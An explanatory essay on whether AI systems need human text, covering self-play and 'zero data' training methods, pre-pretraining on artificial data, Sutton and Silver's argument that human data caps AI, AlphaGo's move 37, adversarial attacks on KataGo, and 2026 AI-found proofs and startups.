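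In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution. Both provide a starting point that makes further learning practical. But in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet.

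Evolution and pretraining also provide different starting points. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information by Cotra's count, far too little to store what an educated adult knows. Evolution produced a brain that can learn from limited experience, while pretraining puts a great deal of knowledge into a model's weights. Learning from text may therefore save a model from having to rediscover calculus but not give it a child's ability to learn from a few examples.

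Estimates of the computation needed to simulate evolution vary widely. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists several criticisms of Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations. One is that Cotra counted only nervous systems, but a simulation would also need an environment, which could raise the total to 10⁴⁵ operations or, if it included every molecule on Earth, 10⁶⁰. Another is that people can only observe a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution usually fails to do so, a typical attempt would need more computation, perhaps as much as 10⁴⁷ operations. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, also disputes the calculation, but accepts that using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce human-level intelligence.

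All of these figures are for repeating evolution, which a designer would have no reason to do. Cotra notes that animal populations depended on food and space, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy measure of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood. A designer could test the desired ability directly. Neural network training also calculates how to adjust every weight after each batch of examples, whereas natural selection acts only on whole animals, through the number of offspring they leave. For such reasons, Cotra gave only a 10% probability to training needing about as much computation as evolution, and about 10% to it needing more.

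Cotra's evidence included AlphaStar. By these estimates, its training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet its behaviour was far more complex than that of the earliest animals with neurons. But AlphaStar learned from human games, which spared it part of the search. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it started from random weights. Its training took 3 × 10²³ operations, equal to about 0.03 seconds of evolution at Cotra's average rate.

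This shows that directed learning from scratch can take far less trial and error than natural selection, at least for a game with exact rules and a clear winner. We don't know how much it would take to learn to reason about the world in general without human text, because researchers have so far trained language models that way only on a small scale.

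## Can a language model be trained with no human text at all?

A language model can learn useful patterns without any human text, but researchers have shown this only with very small models. No model could learn facts or vocabulary that way. Many systems described as using "zero data" start from a model pretrained on human text and leave out only the practice questions. A few start from random weights, but most of those work in a formal language, such as the notation of geometry.

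### Zero questions, not zero text

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one pretrained model both sets and solves tasks about short Python programs. In each task, the model must work out what a program returns, find an input that produces a given result, or write a program from examples of what it does. Python runs every proposed program to confirm that it works and to supply the correct answer.

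The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for setting useful ones. If it solves a task in a share *p* of its attempts, it earns 1 − *p* for having set the task, or nothing if *p* is 0 or 1. For example, it earns 0.875 for setting a task that it solves once in eight attempts.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming and mathematics from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best model of the same size trained on problems people collected. But in mathematics alone, the Qwen model scored 39.1%, while a model trained on 484,000 such problems scored 45.8%. Larger base models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points with 14 billion. This suggests the method depends on what the base model has already learned from text.

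*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped even the Python check. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, and the Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match it. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score by 6.49 points. According to the project page, 5.48 of those points came in the first of three rounds.

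The majority answer can be wrong, in which case training rewards the Solver for repeating a common mistake. VentureBeat reported that 79% of majority answers were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions became harder.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that both methods can also stop improving a model early or even make it worse. They suggest that the models reinforce their own errors and keep returning to familiar kinds of question. On nine benchmarks, R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.9% to 53.7%. Mixing in about 11,600 human examples raised the average to 56.7%, slightly above the 56.0% of a model trained on the full set of 232,000.

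Careful filtering may prevent some of these failures. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that training stayed stable under every reward tested when a strict filter controlled which self-made tasks were used, but that none of those rewards kept it stable without the filter. Absolute Zero has a filter of this kind, which runs each program twice and rejects any that fails or gives two different results.

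In these papers, "zero data" refers to the questions and answers used in reinforcement learning. *Agent0* and *Dr. Zero* (2026), which train models to use tools and search for information, use similar labels and also start from a pretrained model. All four resemble DeepSeek's R1-Zero but also remove the human questions.

### Theorems without human proofs

The language model in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, started from random weights and never trained on human proofs. To make its training data, Trinh, Wu and colleagues sampled nearly a billion random geometric set-ups (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024). A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, then worked out what followed from each one. For every conclusion, the system traced back which parts of the set-up the proof needed. This produced 100 million different theorems with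 their proofs.

Some proofs need a point that the theorem doesn't mention. A proof about triangle ABC, for example, may need the midpoint of BC. The engine can't introduce such points, so the language model learned to suggest them. When the engine gets stuck on a problem, the model adds one point and the engine tries again.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine solved 14 alone, 18 with human-written advice on where to add points, and 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points. Training on artificial theorems therefore helped more here than GPT-4's general knowledge from text, although GPT-4 was given only instructions and a few examples.

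People still supplied the rules of deduction, the methods for algebra with angles and lengths, and a list of constructions, such as finding the centre of a triangle. They also translated the olympiad problems into a special notation, which can't express some geometry problems, such as inequalities.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory (a branch of algebra) but no ready-made theorems or proofs. A randomly initialised model has to propose statements and then prove them. An untrained model would normally write gibberish, so Minimo allows only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement.

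At first, Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, because most were false or too difficult. But a failed attempt often proves something else along the way. A search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo saves that result as a theorem and trains on its proof. Without this step, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

Over five rounds of training, the average length of Minimo's proofs in group theory rose from 2.67 to 5 steps. It also proved more of the theorems in a logic textbook that it had not trained on. However, it could not use theorems it had already proved, so every proof started from the axioms. It made conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. One of its last conjectures in group theory was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))). Since *e* is the element that leaves everything unchanged, this amounts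 to little more than *e* = *e*. The axioms determine which statements are true but not which are interesting, and Minimo had no human examples to learn that from.

Both projects kept human-made rules and an automatic check, as AlphaGo Zero did. These were enough to learn a formal language, but English has no complete set of rules from which a program could work out what people write.

### Predicting text after learning from programs

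Cowsik and colleagues tested a method much closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained two small networks from random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator wrote short programs, a computer ran them, and the learner practised predicting the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255 that can represent a character, part of a pixel's colour or a moment of sound, so the researchers could test the same learner on text, images and audio.

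The programming language has eight basic instructions, which can in principle express any computation. Every sequence of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator produces something for the learner to predict. But the learner gains very little from most programs.

Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the generator for writing useful programs. Rewarding it for output that the learner predicts badly would fail, because random bytes are always hard to predict and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead favoured programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. In simplified form, the reward is:

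*r* = |*g* · *d*|

Here *g* is the change in the learner's weights that would most quickly improve its prediction of the program's output. The other change, *d*, is how the weights have actually moved since the halfway point of training so far. The formula multiplies the two changes for each weight, adds the results and ignores the sign. (The full version also scales each weight by the size of its training steps.)

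Suppose the learner has only two weights, which have recently moved by 0.4 and 0.1. An output that would change them by 2 and 1 scores (0.4 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.9. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly would change neither weight, so it scores 0. Random bytes would change the weights by amounts unrelated to the learner's progress, such as −1 and 4, which also score 0.

The researchers chose this reward after trying several at small scale. They measured predictions in bits per byte, where lower is better and giving all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8. With this reward, models with 1 million parameters scored 5.34 on web text. The score was 5.96 when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, and 7.75 when they replaced the generator with random programs. The reward helped, but 5.34 is still a poor score for text, since knowing only how often each character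 occurs in English would give roughly 4.5 to 5.

### How the predictions improved

Larger models and longer training improved the predictions in a regular way. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the results with a power law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵇ

*L* is the loss (the error in bits per byte), *C* is the amount of computation, and *E* is the floor below which more computation would not reduce the loss. For text, the exponent *b* was 0.123, so using ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the gap between the loss and its floor. In earlier studies of models trained directly on text, the same increase removed about 10–20% of the gap.

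| Data | Exponent with self-play | Published exponents for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Code in the C language | 0.116 | 0.17 |

The exponent measures how quickly the loss approaches its floor, and the floor should be higher for a model that never trains on the real data. These figures therefore don't mean that self-play is a better way to learn about text or images. The published figures also come from other models and datasets, so the comparison is rough.

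The researchers trained other models on random programs in the same language, with shorter programs more likely, to test whether the generator was necessary. These models' predictions improved much more slowly. Within 512 rounds, the trained generator had written programs that produced geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences. A random sample of 164 million programs contained none that produced any of these sequences.

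A second comparison used artificial grammars, which are small sets of random rules for building strings with nested phrases. People had designed this data to resemble the structure of sentences. Models trained on it predicted text and code better than the self-play models, which were trained on programs the generator had found by itself, but they did worse on images, music and speech. The weaker result on text is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to train a language model through self-play.

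Self-play did give the learner a broader ability for in-context learning, which means picking up tasks from examples in its input without any change to its weights. After enough examples, the learner was almost always right at reversing a string, looking up a value in a list of pairs, and following instructions to add and remove items from a stack. It also made progress at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers. In addition, it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half after eight. Models trained on grammars did well only at looking up values, and those trained on random programs showed little ability at any of the tasks.

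The experiment was a test of principle, and every model had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers tuned some settings on web text and DNA, so the results for images and audio are somewhat cleaner than the result for text. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language for operations that human programmers often use, such as clearing a memory cell. The random programs had the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts can't explain why the generator did better.

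| System | Starting weights | Training material | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on human text | Its own programming tasks | Python and the three types of task |
| R-Zero | Pretrained on human text | Its own mathematics questions | The majority-vote rule |
| AlphaGeometry | Random | 100 million artificial theorems | Rules of deduction and a list of constructions |
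| Minimo | Random | Its own conjectures and proofs | Axioms, a proof checker and tree search |
| Cowsik and colleagues' learner | Random | Output of generated programs | The programming language, the reward and settings tuned on real data |

### General structure and particular facts

Training on the output of programs can help a model predict English because some predictions may only require copying, which a model can learn from many kinds of data. Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and mentions the city again two sentences later. Predicting the first mention requires some information about Curie, but predicting the second may only require copying the name from earlier in the passage.

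Copying is an example of what Cowsik and colleagues call "universal" structure, as opposed to contingent information such as Curie's birthplace. They propose that a model's loss depends on both:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*F*ᵝ + *K*/*S*ᵞ

*N* is the number of parameters, *F* is the amount of information about the particular world, and *S* is the amount of general structure in the training data. The other letters are constants. Self-play increases *S* but not *F*, so no amount of self-play changes the part of the loss that comes from missing facts, including facts about spelling and vocabulary.

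Ordinary pretraining increases *F* and *S* together, so it is hard to tell what a model gains from each. In self-play, only *S* could grow, and the loss still fell at a broadly similar rate. From this, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that general structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more text.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure *F* or *S* separately, so other explanations could fit just as well. Artificial grammars worked with text but not with images, which also suggests that two categories are too few. Nested phrases seem more useful for some kinds of data than for others, even though they are not a fact about the world.

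### Artificial data before human text

If a model can learn general structure from artificial data, a developer could train it on that data first and then on human text. Researchers call the first stage *pre-pretraining*. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a 24-million-parameter model, using self-play as the first stage. The model then needed 421 million bytes of image data to finish learning, compared with 588 million when it started from random weights. For audio, it needed 320 million instead of 496 million. Its lead over the model that started from random weights had narrowed considerably by the end, and these figures don't include the self-play.

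Simpler artificial data can help too. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The most useful strings allowed pairs to cross, as in "([)]", much as the links between related words can cross in some sentences. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on these strings and then on text matched a model trained only on text, while using 33% fewer tokens in total.

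The type and amount of artificial data mattered. In tests with a smaller model, random strings made later learning worse, so the benefit didn't come from extra training alone. Bracket training helped most at about 33 million tokens, and more than that reduced the benefit. The parts of the network that had learned to match brackets remained important for judging grammar after the model trained on text.

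*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses changing patterns on a grid instead of brackets. Each of the 144 cells has one of ten values. For each sequence, a new small random neural network sets the rule for updating every cell based on its own value and its neighbours' values. To predict what comes next, the language model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers discarded sequences as too simple if a file-compression program could shrink them to less than half their size.

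They trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training them on text, code or mathematics. For models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 4–6%. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The models also reached the same level up to 1.6 times as fast as those without the extra stage. The gains in reasoning were smaller. On school-level word problems, for example, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

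In tests by Lee and colleagues, training first on the patterns worked even better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers hope developers will eventually be able to do all pretraining on artificial data, then use a small, carefully chosen collection of text to teach the model what words mean.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that hope. The researchers first repeated one of the experiments with grid patterns and found a similar benefit, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity. They then shrank the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, from a typical size of 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grid patterns disappeared. The patterns may therefore have helped partly by compensating for a poor starting point. However, the researchers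 did not adjust the amount of pattern training to suit the new starting values.

They next added the artificial training to 336-million-parameter models without reducing the amount of text. Both brackets and grid patterns helped when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a person may learn from. With 1 billion tokens and the best starting values, the benefit disappeared. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 10,000 times as many.

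A developer also has to decide whether the computation would be better used on text. When Stern and colleagues held total computation equal, artificial data never led to better predictions of text than training on text alone. This was true even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them, and also when they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 1% of which were brackets or grid patterns.

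One possible reason is that the models forget what they learned from the artificial data, since they started to get worse at predicting it as soon as training on text began. Including a little artificial data throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve predictions of text. Models that forget how to predict brackets may still keep some of what they learned from them. Hu and colleagues found that the model still used some of the same parts of its network for grammar as it had for brackets.

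Stern and colleagues' largest model was smaller than Lee and colleagues' largest. Lee and colleagues reported larger benefits for that model on one of the text collections. Stern and colleagues also did less tuning in their biggest experiments. But they tuned the models with and without artificial data equally, and they found no sign that the artificial data would become more valuable with more computation.

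They tested only fixed kinds of artificial data, not a generator that adapts to the learner. Neither they nor Cowsik and colleagues compared training on such a generator's output with training on text using the same amount of computation. Even models trained on artificial grammars predicted text better than models trained on the adaptive programs, so those programs would need to improve a great deal to compete with text as training data.

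## Does a human starting point limit how far a system can go?

A human starting point has not stopped AI systems from going beyond what people knew. AlphaGo began with human games and found a move that human players would almost never have chosen. In 2026, AI systems that almost certainly began with human text proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A limit is more plausible for systems that only imitate people. Starting from human data may still make some discoveries harder to reach.

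### The case for a ceiling

The idea that human knowledge holds AI back owes much to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that uses far more computation for search or learning overtakes the program. In 1997, for example, a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.

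David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, later joined Sutton in applying the argument to language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitation alone probably can't reach superhuman intelligence in many important areas, because human records don't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They want systems to learn mainly from experience, the data a system generates by acting and observing the results. This data can become more advanced as the system improves, while the supply of human text is limited.

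"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a model trained on human reasoning may inherit its mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each set of ideas by testing them against the world, which a model that only studies human writing can't do.

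The argument that a human starting point limits a system combines three claims that need different evidence: that a system trained only by imitation can't outperform its source, that reinforcement learning from a human start stays close to that start, and that human data draws researchers away from better methods.

### Imitation without practice

Imitation can produce a better player than any of the people it copies. Suppose each player has a 40% chance of finding the best move in a position and a 10% chance of making each of six different mistakes. A network that learned these probabilities exactly and always played the most likely move would find the best move every time. But if 60% of the players made the same mistake, the network would always make it too. Imitation can therefore average out errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that most people share, such as a widespread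 belief in spirits.

A language model can also combine knowledge from different people. It may contain more medical knowledge than any lawyer has and more legal knowledge than any doctor has, so it can exceed each person it learned from without containing anything new to humanity.

Adding search raises the limit further. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, the program whose network had learned only from human games became stronger than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional. Most of the online players whose games trained the network were probably weaker than that professional, so search must have provided much of the program's strength.

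Sutton's recent criticism of generative AI also concerns what happens after imitation. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton divides discovery into producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. An ordinary generative model produces variations but doesn't evaluate them, so it may produce a valuable new idea and then lose it. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and only one is valid, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of being the valid one. A proof checker would find it every time, and the model could then train on it.

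Sutton accepts that systems can make real discoveries if they have a way to evaluate their output. The examples include AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, all of which started from human data. So by Sutton's own account, a system that starts from human data can still make discoveries if it can test its output.

The claim that imitation alone has a ceiling is therefore largely right, provided the ceiling is understood as everything people have recorded rather than the ability of a typical person. The claim has little bearing on today's leading models because their developers no longer rely on imitation alone.

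### Where practice can get stuck

Reinforcement learning could keep a system near its human starting point, because the system mostly tries actions to which it already assigns a high probability. This happened in many, but not all, of the repeated-sampling tests of small language models.

Another reason is that developers often train language models with scores from people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton say this usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system can't learn a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They contrast these scores with grounded rewards, which measure what actually happens.

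They illustrate the difference with a cake recipe. Suppose a system suggests an unusual ingredient. If an expert reads the recipe, expects the cake to taste bad and gives it a low score, training makes the system less likely to suggest the ingredient again. If people bake the cake and report that they enjoyed it, the system learns to keep the ingredient. Both scores come from people, but only the tasters' score depends on how the cake turned out.

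This ceiling comes from the expert's scoring, not from the starting point. A system that started from random weights would hit it if the same expert scored its recipes, while a system that started by reading cookbooks could avoid it by learning from the tasters. "Impenetrable" also overstates the ceiling, because people can often recognise a good solution they could never have found themselves.

### Imitation as a basis for experience

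In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel defended starting from human data, arguing that imitation gives a model a good "prior", an initial sense of which approaches are reasonable. The model then gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

Sutton replied that a prior has to be a guess about something that can turn out true or false. In his view, a model trained to predict text has no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. Patel pointed to models that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning with known rules, whereas knowledge of the physical world has to come from observation.

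Reinforcement learning supplies the standard that Sutton says is missing. R1-Zero is rewarded for each correct answer, so the probabilities it learned from text become a guess about which answers will be rewarded, and training corrects that guess. Sutton's objection is strong against a base model but much weaker against one trained further with reinforcement learning. The reply about the physical world is stronger, because few physical tasks can be checked as quickly and reliably as those in mathematics.

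Patel continued the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), where he compared human text to fossil fuels, a limited resource that helped civilisation reach the point where it could use renewable energy. He also treated imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous, with imitation as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon.

A simple case shows what this means. Suppose a model guesses the next token and earns 1 point if the guess matches what a person wrote, and 0 otherwise. If *p* is the probability it gives to the person's token, its average reward is also *p*. Reinforcement learning changes the weights θ in the direction that raises this average:

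∂*p* / ∂θ = *p* · ∂ log *p* / ∂θ

The right-hand side is the imitation update multiplied by *p*. Both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, but if *p* is 1 in 100,000, the average push from reinforcement learning is 100,000 times weaker. The comparison supports Patel's view that imitation is an efficient way to begin. It doesn't address Sutton's complaint about what the model learns, because the reward still measures agreement with a person rather than the effects of an action.

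Patel also appealed to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how people learn. Henrich argues that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Young hunters copy their elders and sometimes make small improvements, which the next generation copies. Sutton accepted this account but considered such imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. The example is still evidence against a fixed limit, because hunting methods could never have become so elaborate if copying prevented people from improving on what they copied.

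### What move 37 showed

The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous case of a system going beyond its human examples. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a move diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually make this move closer to the edge. AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo's search still used move probabilities learned from people, but it could choose an improbable move if it rated the resulting positions highly. The move shows that a system that starts from human data isn't limited to playing as people do.

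A human starting point can still limit a system in practice, depending on how much searching and further training the system does. Google put the probability of move 37 at 1 in 10,000. At that probability, AlphaGo would visit a likely rival move about 4,000 times before the exploration bonus favoured move 37. If people had considered the move so bad that its probability was one in a billion, that number would have been about 400 million, and AlphaGo might never have examined the move seriously, however good it was.

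Further training can weaken that limit by changing the probabilities. AlphaGo Master, which trained on human games and then through self-play, still lost to AlphaGo Zero, but the two programs differed in too many other ways for the loss to be attributed to the human start.

### The theorems of 2026

Mathematics provides stronger evidence than a single Go move, because a proof of an open problem is new to everyone. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed.

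The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies also provided versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

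In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

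The developers have published little about how they trained the models behind these proofs. But every leading language model so far has been trained on human text, so all three results almost certainly came from systems that started from human data.

Silver and Sutton state that systems trained with "human-centric" reinforcement learning can't go beyond existing human knowledge. These proofs show that the statement is false for mathematics if it covers any system that starts from human text. If it covers only systems that people score by their own judgement, the proofs are a poor test, because a proof checker can provide a grounded reward.

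The theorems are not enough to determine how much human text, reinforcement learning, search during the task and expert guidance each contributed. A new proof may also combine techniques that mathematicians already knew. People chose the problems and defined the objects in them, so the proofs are not evidence that the systems would have developed such questions alone. The proofs also leave open whether a system without human text would eventually have gone further, because nobody has built one capable of comparable mathematics.

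Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world also still applies. A system can test millions of proof steps in a computer, while a drug trial takes months or years. Silver and Sutton describe this delay as a natural brake on AI progress. It would slow a system that starts from human data, but a system without that data would also have to repeat experiments whose results people have already published.

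### Gaps in self-taught play

Learning without human examples can also limit a system. In 2022, researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of the self-taught Go program KataGo. The attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It won by exploiting a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, though the attacker wasn't a strong player in general.

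In the best-known attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small enemy group, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. In 2023, a strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during the games. Other leading Go programs had similar weaknesses.

Self-play can leave gaps in a program's skill because both sides share the same habits. If neither copy tries a strategy, the program gets no practice against it, and its results don't reveal the weakness. Even billions of training positions can leave out one that an unusual opponent can easily create.

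KataGo's developers added examples of the ring-shaped positions to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. By 2024, researchers had also tried training the program against a series of new attackers and replacing its network with one of a different design. These changes helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every modified version tested.

Starting from human games might not have prevented the problem, since such large rings are uncommon in human games too. People can deal with them by working out which stones are about to run out of empty neighbouring points. The weakness suggests that a lack of variety in a system's experience can limit it, whether that experience comes from people or from self-play. It also shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that a careful amateur would avoid.

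### Does human data distract researchers?

Sutton's most cautious claim is about researchers rather than what a system can learn. In the interview with Patel, Sutton agreed that one could always begin with human knowledge and then switch to a method that scales. Sutton saw no reason in principle why this had to be bad, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this was because people become "locked into the human knowledge approach".

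*The Bitter Lesson* gives some reasons why a human starting point might limit a system. Researchers who spend time building in human knowledge have less time for general methods, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge can also make a program too complicated to benefit from more computation.

AlphaGo shows that a human starting point does not always limit how far a system can go. Its developers soon dropped the human games and kept the tree search and self-play they had developed while using them. Language-model developers have also shifted a growing share of their computation from imitation to reinforcement learning. In both cases, early success with human data gave researchers a working system to improve.

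The essay's history is also less clearly about human data than later debates suggest. Most of its examples concern knowledge that researchers wrote into programs by hand. In speech recognition, statistical methods won, and later deep learning with huge training sets did, but these systems still learned from recordings of people speaking. Sutton told Patel that it is an interesting question whether language models fit the lesson, because they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge.

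However, there is some evidence that the success of language models distracted researchers. Silver and Sutton note that it led them to neglect older parts of reinforcement learning, including value functions, exploration and models of how the world responds to actions. R1-Zero, for instance, had no value network. We can't settle the question from past research, because nobody knows what the field would have achieved with the same effort put into learning from experience. Silver and Sutton have each started a company that may provide a better test.

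### The companies betting on experience

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge through its own actions. Its investors describe an unusually strict version of the idea. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the system will learn without pretraining or imitation, in a world "built to teach it". Index Ventures, in *The Superlearner*, expects it to rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them.

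That plan would remove human demonstrations but not all human input, since someone still has to design the world and its rewards. It is also stricter than the approach in Silver and Sutton's own paper, which suggests that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning. Their leading example, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

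*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Its new staff include three researchers who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which depended on human games throughout its training. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company agreed in June to use Google Cloud's chips. These announcements offer no experimental evidence that the approach works.

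Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Its long-term goal is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and planning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the founders' "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders extend this argument to simulators and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

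They object as much to a system that stops learning as to one that starts with human data. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but a finished copy no longer learns from the games it plays, so it would also fail Oak Lab's test. A system that began with human text and then kept learning from the world might pass. Sutton told Patel that people can provide prior knowledge if the system has a goal to check it against. Oak Lab's aims therefore rule out dependence on a fixed dataset more clearly than they rule out all human information.

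Oak Lab has published an early result on one part of the problem. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that standard training methods tend to learn random noise along with useful patterns, because they spread the correction for each error across all of a network's weights. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals to follow.

NetworkIDBD builds on IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's that gives each weight its own learning speed. Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a coin toss. Corrections to the weight for today's temperature tend to go in the same direction until the weight is right, so IDBD lets that weight change faster. Corrections to the coin-toss weight go up or down at random, so IDBD slows its changes, and the program gradually learns to ignore the coin. In Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD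 learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed the standard method. Better learning from noisy experience would help any system that keeps training after its release, including one that starts from human text.
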